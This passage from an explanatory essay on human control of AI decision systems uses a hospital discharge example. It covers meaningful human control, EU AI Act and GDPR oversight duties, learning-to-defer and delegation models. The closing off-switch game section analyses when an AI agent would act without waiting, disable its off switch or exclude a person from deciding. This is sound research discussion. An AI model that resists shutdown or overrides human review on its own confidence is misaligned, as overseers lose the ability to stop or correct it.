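A ship's navigation team can share its thinking freely because everyone on board knows who can order the engines to slow. Shared cognition under human control applies the same principle to people and AI systems. Either may interpret the X-ray, add an option or question the goal, but people settle the goal and criteria, decide when to stop, and make the final judgment. If the doctor and the AI system still disagree about the man with pneumonia after sharing all the evidence, the doctor's view prevails.

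A doctor who signs whatever appears on her screen also has final authority, so supporters of the model add conditions that human control must meet. The best-known ones come from a debate about weapons.

### Meaningful human control

An autonomous weapon, once launched, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Critics argue that such weapons can't reliably tell soldiers from civilians, that a machine should never decide whether a person dies, and that there may be nobody to hold responsible when a weapon kills unlawfully. To address these concerns, the campaign group Article 36 promoted the principle of "meaningful human control", under which people rather than computers control decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them.

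The principle won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required. Some scholars thought a person had to decide on each attack shortly before it happened, while another thought commanders only had to follow NATO's targeting procedures before launching the weapon.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) looked for a definition of meaningful human control that engineers could design for, and found that neither being present nor following procedure was enough. A person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is present but has no real control. A commander can follow every procedure and still misunderstand the weapon. Presence is also not necessary, because people can control events that happen far away and long after they have acted.

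Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from a 1998 theory by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza about when people are responsible for ordinary actions. The theory requires that the process leading to an action respond to reasons and be the person's own. An agoraphobic may see an excellent reason to go outside and help someone but be unable to do it, so the process doesn't respond to reasons. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but the reasons are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that run partly through machines, citing Clark and Chalmers's idea that thinking can extend beyond the head. The first requirement becomes the tracking condition, and the second becomes the tracing condition.

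### Tracking: would the answer change?

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain "respond" with the example of an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. Its correct answers did not reveal this, so to find out what a system tracks, we have to ask what it would do if the facts were different.

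They take this test from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In the pneumonia case, let P stand for "someone at home can watch him tonight". The system tracks P if both of these statements hold:

- If P were true, the system would treat him as a patient with someone at home.
- If P were false, it would not.

The estimate based on 3,000 patients fails because it is 4 per cent whether or not he lives alone. An estimate that accounts for his household could pass even if it were sometimes wrong, since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must set a reasonable threshold for reliability.

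The system also has to track people's reasons. If the senior doctors decided that a nurse's evening visit made it safe for such patients to go home, the system's recommendations should change accordingly.

Those reasons can come from designers, managers or lawmakers as well as the person at the screen, and they can be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has it under meaningful human control, which is why she is guilty. Likewise, managers who knowingly set the discharge limit too high in order to empty beds control the system and are answerable for the harm.

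### Tracing: does anyone both understand and answer?

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

This responsibility can begin well before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to airline pilots, who normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. Pilots have a duty to check beforehand that the cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. But they can't inspect everything, so they rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of these failed, responsibility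 may lie with that person. Designers must not make the pilot's check impossible or unduly difficult.

### A signature without control

Suppose the software company's engineers know that their risk estimate ignores whether a patient lives alone, but assume that doctors will allow for this. The doctor on duty knows that she will have to answer for the discharge, but she assumes that "similar patients" means patients in similar homes. At three in the morning she sees a risk estimate of 4 per cent and signs the discharge of a man who lives alone.

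This arrangement fails both conditions even though a doctor signed. The recommendation would have been the same if the patient had lived with a nurse. Control also requires someone who both understands the system's limitation and feels responsible for the decision, but here the engineers had only the understanding and the doctor only the sense of responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it.

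Another hospital could meet the conditions for human control. Before it starts using the system, its head of emergency medicine has staff test it on old cases, changing one fact at a time. They find that whether a patient lives alone makes no difference to the estimate. She has the company add this factor, and until the new version passes the same test, patients who live alone go to a doctor without an estimate. She approves the 5 per cent limit in writing, knowing that she will answer for it. The doctor on duty can see which past patients the estimate is based on, has time to examine the man, and can admit him against the recommendation.

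Keeping some patients away from the system is a legitimate way to meet the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists. Engineers can improve the car, or the city can give it a separate lane.

Their conditions don't always require a signature. Under them, the second hospital could let the system discharge the simplest cases on its own and still control it. The model of shared cognition under human control is stricter because it reserves the final judgment for people.

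### Two thinkers, one leader

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven focus mainly on responsibility and say little about how people and machines should think together. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, starts from the joint cognitive system and makes the person its leader. Xu treats the person and the AI system as two "cognitive agents" that both perceive the situation, work out what it means, predict what will happen next and monitor each other. The hospital's system might detect that the doctor is exhausted, for instance, while she keeps track of what it is doing. Either can take the initiative, but the person keeps the final decision, "especially in critical contexts".

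Xu insists on this partly because Shneiderman worries that treating AI systems as teammates will make people lose control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* supports partnerships between people and AI on the same condition.

*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) argues that people should lead AI systems but need not make every decision. It opposes giving people and AI systems equal roles on the grounds that this undermines human agency. Its example is an advanced self-driving car that handles routine driving while a person keeps the authority to step in or override it.

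As that example shows, a driver who hasn't followed the road for half an hour has the authority to take over but may not be able to use it. Xu recommends override controls, explanations and logs of who did what. But the rule that people keep the final decision doesn't by itself distinguish the two hospitals, since a doctor has the final decision in both.

### Ru's five dimensions

Ru's framework, revised in September 2026, offers a way to look for the difference. It describes how a person's thinking is organised when an AI system regularly takes part in it. The table adds its other three dimensions to execution and cognitive governance:

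| Dimension | What it describes | In the pneumonia case | What could record it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution locus | Who carries out each step | AI system measures the shadow; doctor examines the man | List of tasks, version history |
| Cognitive governance | Who directs the thinking | Doctor asks for a comparison with patients who live alone | Who set the criteria, started checks and closed the case |
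| Representational reorganization | What the person now takes the problem to be | "Low-risk pneumonia" becomes "a sick man with nobody at home" | Doctor's description of the case before and after she sees the AI output |
| Process organization | How the steps connect and in what order | Doctor examines him before she sees the estimate, or afterwards | Timestamps |
| Reachable cognitive space | Which ideas still have a chance to come up | A nurse's visit is on the list, or nobody thinks of it | Options the doctor is considering at several points |

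Each dimension can change while others stay the same. If the hospital hides the estimate until the doctor has examined the man, the same people do the same work in a different order, and she still makes the decision.

An AI system may also both widen and narrow a person's thinking in the same case. It might suggest a nurse's visit that the doctor hadn't considered, while its neat summary leads her to drop a vague worry that the man seems confused. Ru predicts that both effects can occur together, but the evidence for each comes from separate studies of design and writing. To test the prediction, researchers would need the doctor's notes from before she saw the summary, and a comparison group, because people also drop half-formed ideas when they don't use AI.

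To measure cognitive governance, researchers would record who set the goal and criteria, who decided to continue or stop, who started any checks and who made the final judgment. In Ru's view, it is not enough that a person made the final click.

Suppose a hospital reviews 100 discharges, all signed by the same doctor. In 70, the AI system supplied the criteria, the doctor started no checks, and the case closed once the form was filled in. In the other 30, she changed the comparison group or ordered another test. The hospital could not distinguish the two groups by the signatures alone.

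Even these records can't show what she was thinking. She may have accepted a recommendation because she trusted the system, was in a hurry, or had already reached the same view. Ru therefore recommends combining logs with other evidence, such as interviews in which people watch recordings of their own work. Researchers should ask few questions during the work, because questions can change how people do it.

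The framework sets no pass mark. A hospital could use it to find out that its doctors governed 30 cases in 100, but would have to decide for itself whether 30 was enough.

### What EU law requires of an overseer

European law already turns some of these ideas into duties. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers (the companies that supply AI systems) to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026). Oversight is meant to deal with the risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that these requirements cover matters such as data, accuracy, record keeping and cybersecurity.

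The provider must make it possible for the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Ability under Article 14 | For the pneumonia doctor |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows whether the estimate considers household, and notices if blood results stop arriving |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output | She remembers that a low figure may sway her |
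| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that "4 per cent" is the share of comparison patients who got dangerously worse |
| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | She admits him against the recommendation |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She halts an automatic discharge |

Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, have a separate duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital in the first example probably breaks this rule, since nobody trained its doctor in what the estimate leaves out. Neither article requires a person to make every decision or sets a minimum time for a check.

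These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment of 8 July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two start dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III. These include employment, education and access to essential services, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original date was 2 August 2026.
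- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

Either date could apply to a hospital system. Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists emergency patient triage, while medical devices come under the product rules. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that negotiators settled a long dispute in May 2026 by agreeing to keep AI medical devices within the high-risk regime. The software that estimates the man's risk is probably a medical device, so its provider would have until August 2028.

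### When a score is the decision

Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

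The second hospital's plan to discharge simple cases automatically would therefore need one of these exceptions, even if it met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions. Adding a doctor who approves everything wouldn't change that. European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

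The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that it merely supplied scores while its customers made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low enough score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in applicants' legal protection, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank generally couldn't.

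In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the court looked for real authority and found that the agency held it, although the bank had formal authority. The reasoning fits a hospital whose doctors almost always follow an outside company's risk estimate. The ruling may not cover that hospital, though, because it concerned credit and contracts. The court also gave no figure for how often people must follow a score before they "draw strongly" on it.

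### Rules that protect the system

Benjamin Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies that prescribe human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He argued that the policies then give faulty or controversial systems a legitimacy they don't deserve, because an agency can answer any complaint by pointing to the person in charge.

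*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the AI Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias, and that the duty to enable awareness of the bias is hard to enforce. A doctor with twenty patients waiting may know that she relies too much on an AI system and still have no time to do otherwise.

Green would keep the overseers but have agencies justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review and approve the proposal. This puts the burden of proof on the institution that wants the system.

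When things go wrong, the overseer may also become the "moral crumple zone" that Tomašev and colleagues warn about. The term comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that while a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the machine at the expense of the nearest person. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve had stuck open, but a control-panel light suggested that it was shut, because the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators nevertheless received much of the blame.

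The doctor in the first hospital is in the same position. Her name is on the discharge, while the engineers who left out household information and the managers who gave her four minutes per patient are harder to identify.

Critics also call meaningful human control itself too vague, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly concede the point. Their tracking condition refers to "relevant" reasons, and people can disagree about which those are. Nor does the condition rank competing reasons, such as a patient's wish to sleep in his own bed, the doctor's concern for his safety and the bed manager's need for a bed for an operation at eight.

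### Making the conditions checkable

One reply to the charge of vagueness is to work out the conditions for a particular technology. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, do this with tracking for cars that switch between human and automatic driving. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that designers of any system can work towards. The hospital could check for each of them:

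- **A stated moral domain.** The designers specify where the system can work and where it ought to, and keep it within those limits. The hospital could enter a test patient who lives alone and see whether the system refuses to give an estimate.
- **Compatible pictures of the task.** People and the AI system need matching representations of their roles and limits. In a car, the dangerous case is a driver who believes the car has control while the car's software treats the driver as having it. The hospital could ask its doctors what the estimate leaves out and compare their answers with the software's documentation.
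- **Ability and authority to match responsibility.** People must be able to change what the system does, with enough information, skill and time.
- **Links between human decisions and the system's actions.** Anyone who makes a morally important choice should know at the time that they are responsible for it, and investigators should be able to work back from any outcome to the choices behind it. From the man's discharge, they should be able to reach the January meeting that set the 5 per cent limit.

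Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed the list by brainstorming across disciplines and illustrated it with self-driving cars and automated hiring, so it is not an experimental finding. They accept that the boundaries of the moral domain will remain unclear because people disagree about morals, and that judging whether a system stays within them requires deliberation. People can therefore use the list to check parts of meaningful human control, but not to settle whose reasons should take priority.

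It answers Green only in part, because a hospital could write down a moral domain and keep excellent logs while its doctors approved everything the AI system recommended. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recognise this danger, and say that a manager who merely signs off an AI system's hiring recommendations may lack the ability to control them. But hospitals still need evidence that overseers catch errors, which has to come from experiments and trials.

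The reply to Elish is better, because the third property turns her complaint into a rule. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take it from earlier work on control of machines:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be responsible for more than they have the authority to control, or have authority over more than they can control. On this view, only people can have responsibility, so whatever responsibility a doctor can't fairly carry has to go to other people, such as engineers or managers.

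Suppose a proper check of one discharge takes 12 minutes. If the doctor has 80 minutes for twenty patients, she can properly check only six. The hospital can either call in more doctors or have its managers take responsibility for the other fourteen.

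## Formal models of who should decide

A doctor with time to check six of her twenty patients has to pick the six, and the hospital has to decide what happens to the other fourteen. Economists and computer scientists have built models for choices like these. They use some to compare the results when a person decides a case with the results when an AI system does, some to work out when a check is worthwhile, and others to examine who should hold the right to decide or to stop an action.

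The hospital needs a common unit to weigh harm against time. Let one unit be 12 minutes of the doctor's time, the time a proper check takes. Suppose the hospital counts a wrong decision about a patient as a loss of 100 units, or 20 hours of her time. That figure is a value judgement, so whoever picks it is setting one of the criteria.

### Handing over a case

In the simplest model, either the AI system or the doctor decides each case alone. Let e be the chance that the system gets the case wrong, h the chance that the doctor does, L the loss from a wrong decision and t the cost of the time she needs. The doctor should decide when

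h·L + t < e·L

Suppose she gets 8 per cent of cases wrong and needs 24 minutes per case, so h = 0.08 and t = 2. Her expected cost is 0.08 × 100 + 2 = 10 units.

| Patient | AI system's error rate | Cost if the AI system decides | Cost if the doctor decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 5% | 5 | 10 | AI system |
| Borderline case | 9% | 9 | 10 | AI system |
| Lives alone | 20% | 20 | 10 | Doctor |

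The doctor is only one percentage point more accurate than the system on the borderline patient. Having her decide prevents 1 unit of expected harm but takes 2 units of her time.

Nobody knows e and h for a new patient, so methods called learning to defer estimate them from past cases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) uses each past patient's record, the decision that turned out to be right, and the doctor's decision. It adds a third output, "defer", to the two an ordinary classifier would have, "ward" and "home". In training, the program gets credit for putting a high score on the right answer, and also on "defer" whenever the doctor was right.

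Suppose that for patients with a certain kind of record, "home" was right 80 per cent of the time, "ward" 20 per cent, and the doctor 92 per cent. The ideal scores are proportional to these percentages and sum to one, so they are about 0.42 for "home", 0.10 for "ward" and 0.48 for "defer". "Defer" scores highest, so the case goes to the doctor. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising their training loss leads to this rule, provided the program is flexible enough and has enough data. A penalty for using the doctor's time can also be added.

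Their method trains the classifier and the handover rule together, rather than training the most accurate classifier possible and then comparing its confidence with an estimate of the doctor's. A simple classifier can't learn every kind of case well, so it does more good if it concentrates on the patients doctors tend to get wrong.

*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to cover what information to buy for the person who decides. The method adds up the expected loss, the fee for the expert and the fee for the information, and selects the combination of expert and information with the lowest total. Suppose the fee for a telephone call to the borderline patient's family is 1 unit, and the call lowers the doctor's error rate from 8 to 5 per cent. Her total falls from 10 units to 8, which is less than the system's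 9, so she should now decide the case, after the call.

*Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* applies the idea to chest X-rays showing signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition. Accuracy was 0.869 when the AI system read each image first and deferred to a physician if uncertain, compared with 0.847 for the system alone and 0.808 for physicians alone. The system could decide up to 79 per cent of the cases. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage over the system alone may be smaller than it looks, or absent.

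A system can decide which cases to defer only from what is in its data, and this weakness matters for the man with pneumonia. If the record doesn't mention his household, he looks like an ordinary patient, for whom the error rate is 5 per cent, and the doctor who would have asked about his home never sees him. Mozannar and Sontag recognise that an expert may have such side-information and call it the hard part of the problem.

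The model also treats h as fixed, although handing over a case can change it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which could be caused by conditions such as pneumonia. For the conditions the AI system tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62 per cent of the time without AI and 50 per cent of the time when shown its wrong predictions. A second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those predictions. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians left significantly more conditions untreated than clinicians without AI did. They had all ticked a box confirming that a deferral didn't reveal what the system had predicted.

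An earlier experiment with images, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), found that telling people the model had deferred helped them, but that also showing them its uncertain prediction could do harm. It warns that the result may not hold for other tasks or for experts. A hospital therefore can't estimate h from records made before it had the system. It has to measure how well doctors do on the cases the system defers to them, with the message they will see.

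### When a check pays

Under most of the arrangements described so far, the AI system recommends something and a person checks it. Let d be the share of the system's errors that the doctor catches, f the share of its correct recommendations that she wrongly reverses, and c the cost of the check. A check pays when

[e·d − (1 − e)·f]·L > c

The first term in the brackets counts the errors she removes and the second counts the errors she adds. With L = 100, c = 1 and f = 0.01, a hospital that checks 1,000 recommendations gets these results:

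| AI error rate (e) | Share caught (d) | Errors removed | Errors added | Net gain per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6 | 30 of 50 | 9.5 | +1.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 5 of 50 | 9.5 | −1.45 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 6 of 10 | 9.9 | −1.39 |

In the second and third rows, patients would be better off without the check even if the doctor's time were free. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the doctor has to catch at least 39 per cent of the errors for the check to be worthwhile. At 1 per cent, even a doctor who caught every error and never reversed a correct recommendation would only break even.

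In the third row, the doctor's check does more harm when the stakes are higher, which is when hospitals tend to add checks. If a wrong decision loses 1,000 units instead of 100, the result falls from −1.39 to −4.9, because the doctor still adds more errors than she removes. She could improve the result by reversing fewer correct recommendations, for instance by asking a colleague before she overrules the system. If that cut f to 0.001 without using more resources, the same check would gain about 4 units per patient.

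The formula penalizes both kinds of mistake equally, but a needless night on the ward is usually less harmful than a dangerous discharge. If the penalty for a needless night is only 10 units, the result in the third row improves from −1.39 to −0.50.

Whether an AI tool is worth using also depends on how much work it takes to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worthwhile even with full review if checking its output takes much less work than producing it, as when software copies fields out of documents. It isn't worthwhile if checking takes nearly as much work as deciding, as in tasks that depend on judgment. The paper recommends that buyers ask whether a system can detect its own errors and whether they can trace its citations.

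The doctor can also do a partial check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on drafts written by AI, counting each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Nine lookups covered every line, so a full check took 27 minutes and was worthwhile when more than 4.5 per cent of drafts had an error (27 divided by 600). The reviewer caught 32 per cent of the errors with one lookup, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. At those rates, and ignoring false alarms, a single lookup is worthwhile above an error rate of about 1.6 per cent. The experiment involved no people, but a doctor might similarly ask every patient only who is at home, and do the full 12-minute check for a few.

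The formula is misleading if its terms depend on one another, and d probably depends on e. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are more likely to miss rare things. So when developers cut the system's error rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, d may not stay at 0.6. The paper also warns against looking only at rates. Suppose AI helps people file three times as many applications with a review agency, and better screening halves the agency's error rate. The agency will still approve 50 per cent more harmful applications than before.

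The person who checks may also weigh harm and lost time differently from the hospital. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate and how hard to check, while the institution cares about the result. In the first row of the table, the check reduces expected harm by 2.05 units and takes time valued at 1 unit. If the doctor feels only 40 per cent of the harm but all of the lost time, the check is worth 0.82 units to her, less than the time it takes, so she skips it even if she is neither lazy nor biased.

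Huang and colleagues also prove that small differences in ability can change behaviour abruptly. In the simple formula, a doctor who catches 40 per cent of errors should check every recommendation, while one who catches 38 per cent should check none. Their model lets the amount of checking vary, but a small difference in ability can still move a worker from doing the task herself to delegating it, with or without checks. A hospital may therefore get little warning before its doctors stop checking. The model omits f, so it overstates the value of checking for anyone who often reverses correct answers.

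### Keeping the right to decide, or giving it away

Aghion and Tirole ask a different question: given that one party holds the right to decide, should she keep it? They call her the principal and the other party the agent. Here the principal is the doctor and the agent is the AI system. Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the doctor learns enough about a case to know which option is best.
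- q is the chance that the AI system does.
- B is the benefit, by the doctor's standards, of the option she would pick if informed.
- α is the share of B that she gets from the option the system picks. It is below 1 if, for instance, the system's developers tuned it to save bed-days.

If k is what it costs her to inform herself, her expected payoffs are:

Keeping the right: p·B + (1 − p)·q·α·B − k

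Giving it away: q·α·B + (1 − q)·p·B − k

Suppose the doctor has 80 minutes and needs 20 to learn a case thoroughly. She can do this for four of her twenty patients, so p = 0.2. Let q be 0.9. She decides 20 per cent of the cases on her own information. In 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent, only the system has the information and she approves its proposal, so the system's proposal decides the case even though she holds all the formal authority. In the remaining 8 per cent, neither knows enough, and in the model nothing happens.

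She still does better to keep the right to decide. With B = 100 and α = 0.8, keeping it is worth 20 + 57.6 = 77.6 and giving it away is worth 72 + 2 = 74, before subtracting k. The two arrangements differ only in the 18 per cent of cases where both she and the system are informed, because those are the only cases in which she would overrule it.

Giving away the right to decide can save her the effort of informing herself. If she stops informing herself entirely, the payoff is 72 and k is zero. The 80 minutes she saves come to 4 minutes per patient, worth a third of a unit, which is far less than the 5.6 units she would lose.

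Aghion and Tirole's main argument for delegation is that a subordinate has more reason to study the options if his boss can't overrule him. In this example, delegation would be worthwhile if it raised q from 0.9 to more than 0.96, with p unchanged. It may have that effect on a junior doctor, but giving software more authority doesn't make it work harder.

They also describe an intermediate arrangement called contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can reverse the action, but doing so lowers the principal's payoff. If recalling a patient who has already left lowers the doctor's payoff by 20 units, he will do it only when having the patient on the ward is better for him by more than that, so he leaves the system's smaller mistakes uncorrected.

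In this model an informed agent is never wrong, so the model cannot represent a system that reports a 4 per cent risk with complete confidence because nobody told it to consider who was at home. The model counts that case among the 72 per cent in which approval is sensible, although it is the dangerous case on the ward.

### Effort when the AI system may decide

Having authority may affect the doctor's effort even if it doesn't affect the software's. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, rework Aghion and Tirole's model to study this. The principal is now the hospital, the doctor is its agent, and the AI system investigates on the hospital's behalf. So p becomes the chance that the AI system is informed, and q the chance that the doctor is. The doctor chooses q, and a higher q takes more effort.

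A person puts in at least as much effort when she has the right to decide as when the AI system has it. If she decides, her work matters whenever she is informed, but if the system decides, her work matters only when the system has found nothing. Athey and colleagues describe the danger of letting the system decide as falling "asleep at the wheel".

To put numbers on this, suppose that her effort costs q²/2, that she gains 1 from the option she prefers, and that she gains a share β = 0.5 of that from the option the hospital prefers. Her best choice is q = 1 − β·p if she decides and q = 1 − p if the AI system does. With B = 100 and α = 0.9, where α is now the share of B that the hospital gets from the doctor's preferred option:

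| AI system informed (p) | Doctor informed if she decides | Doctor informed if the AI system decides | Hospital's payoff if she decides | Hospital's payoff if the AI system decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 90 | 90 |
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 81 | 74.4 |
| 95% | 52.5% | 5% | 92.4 | 95.2 |

The doctor should decide if the AI system is informed in 60 per cent of cases, and the AI system should decide if it is informed in 95 per cent. The middle row is also worse than having no AI system, because the doctor's effort falls by more than the system makes up for. If the AI system holds the right to decide, it has to be informed in about 89 per cent of cases before the hospital gains from it.

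Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may rationally choose a less reliable AI system so that its staff keep putting in effort. It might even choose an "antagonistic" one, whose recommendations staff dislike enough to do the work themselves to avoid them. A hospital could not defend using such a system on patients, but it can keep its doctors putting in effort by hiding the AI's estimate until they have examined the patient.

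The result assumes a doctor who would study every case if she had no AI system. With twenty patients at three in the morning, she would already be putting much less effort into each case, so an AI system could reduce that effort by much less, and even a mediocre one may help. There is little evidence on how far real staff behave like this. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on AI and the design of work and found only 14 that bear directly on who has the authority to decide.

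### Letting a person stop the action

In the models described so far, the hospital or the doctor assigns the right to decide. But an AI agent that can act by itself may also be able to avoid being stopped, so it matters whether it has any reason to wait for a person's decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants what the person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the action or switch it off.

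Suppose the action is to send a patient home tonight. Compared with keeping him, this is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. The doctor can find out which, but the AI system can't.

- Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Waiting for a perfect judge is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because she stops every bad discharge and allows every good one.

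Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person to allow or stop an action never lowers the system's expected payoff, and raises it whenever the action could be either good or bad. The system doesn't need a separate rule telling it to obey, because being stopped is evidence that the action was a mistake.

Real judges make mistakes. Let m be the chance that the doctor makes the wrong call, whether the discharge is good or bad. Waiting is now worth

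0.8 × (1 − m) × 10 − 0.2 × m × 20 = 8 − 12m

This is more than 4 as long as m is below one third. Waiting is worth 6.8 if the doctor errs in 10 per cent of cases but only 3.2 if the doctor errs in 40 per cent, so in the second case the system would do better to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. In their own calculations, people err less often when more is at stake, which favours waiting in serious cases.

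Whether the system waits for the doctor depends on its own confidence as well as her skill. Suppose it wrongly puts the chance of a bad discharge at 2 per cent instead of 20. It then calculates that acting is worth 9.4 and waiting 9.8 − 10.2m, so it would wait only for a doctor who errs in fewer than 4 per cent of cases. Because it is overconfident, it no longer waits for the same doctor, whose error rate is still 10 per cent. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a different version of the game: if the person isn't fully rational, the system has to be uncertain or it will disable its off switch. But a system that is far too uncertain is of little use, because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing.

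The original game assumes that giving a judgment doesn't reduce the person's payoff. If each question reduces the doctor's payoff by 1 unit on the same scale, the limit on m falls from one third to one quarter. If the reduction is more than 4 units, even a perfect judge isn't worth asking.

It also assumes that she knows everything relevant that the system knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person knows which version of an operating system her computer runs, and an AI assistant knows which version a piece of code was written for. Running old code on the new version does little harm, but running new code on the old version crashes the computer. Even if the person is perfectly rational, always asking her isn't best, because it gives an average payoff of 1, while running old code immediately and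 asking only about new code gives 1.75.

They also prove that one side can decide alone without any loss if it knows everything the other side knows, or if the other side can pass on everything it has observed. Supporters of human control can therefore aim to give the person all of the system's relevant information. A doctor who receives it can keep the final decision without making the patient worse off, but the proof assumes that she can absorb it all. When communication is limited or information is partial, telling the person more can sometimes, counterintuitively, make it optimal for the system to defer less.

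A supporter of human control could object to this set-up because the AI system determines whether the doctor makes the decision. It has to estimate both its own uncertainty and her error rate, and a mistake in either could wrongly exclude her. The hospital can avoid this by requiring a doctor's signature for every discharge, but it then has to accept some worse outcomes whenever m really is above one third.

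### Advice, authorisation and who acts

In the off-switch game, the robot carries out whatever the person approves. In practice, a proposal can be handled in several ways. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) separates the proposal, the person's evaluation of it and the action that follows. Its AI system can execute an action directly, or propose one as advice or as a request for authorisation.

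| What the AI system does | If the person accepts | If the person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Executes | Nobody asks her | Nobody asks her |
| Advises | She carries out the action | She does what she would have done anyway |
| Requests authorisation | The AI system carries out the action | She takes control and chooses for herself |

Suppose the doctor agrees that the man should go home with a nurse's visit. If the system was advising, she books the nurse herself and may notice that none is free until noon. If it was requesting authorisation, the system makes the booking, and whether a nurse comes depends on its reliability. The chance that the doctor accepts a proposal depends on both the proposal and how much attention she can spare. When her attention is too low, the model switches to a safe fallback.

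Shekhar and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of three bridges. A person who gives little weight to the future takes the safe bridge, worth 16.6. A robot acting alone takes a bridge worth about 120 by its own standards. It could instead advise the person to take a third bridge, which is unpleasant at first but worth 132 in the long run. If ρ is the chance that she accepts, advice is worth

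132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ)

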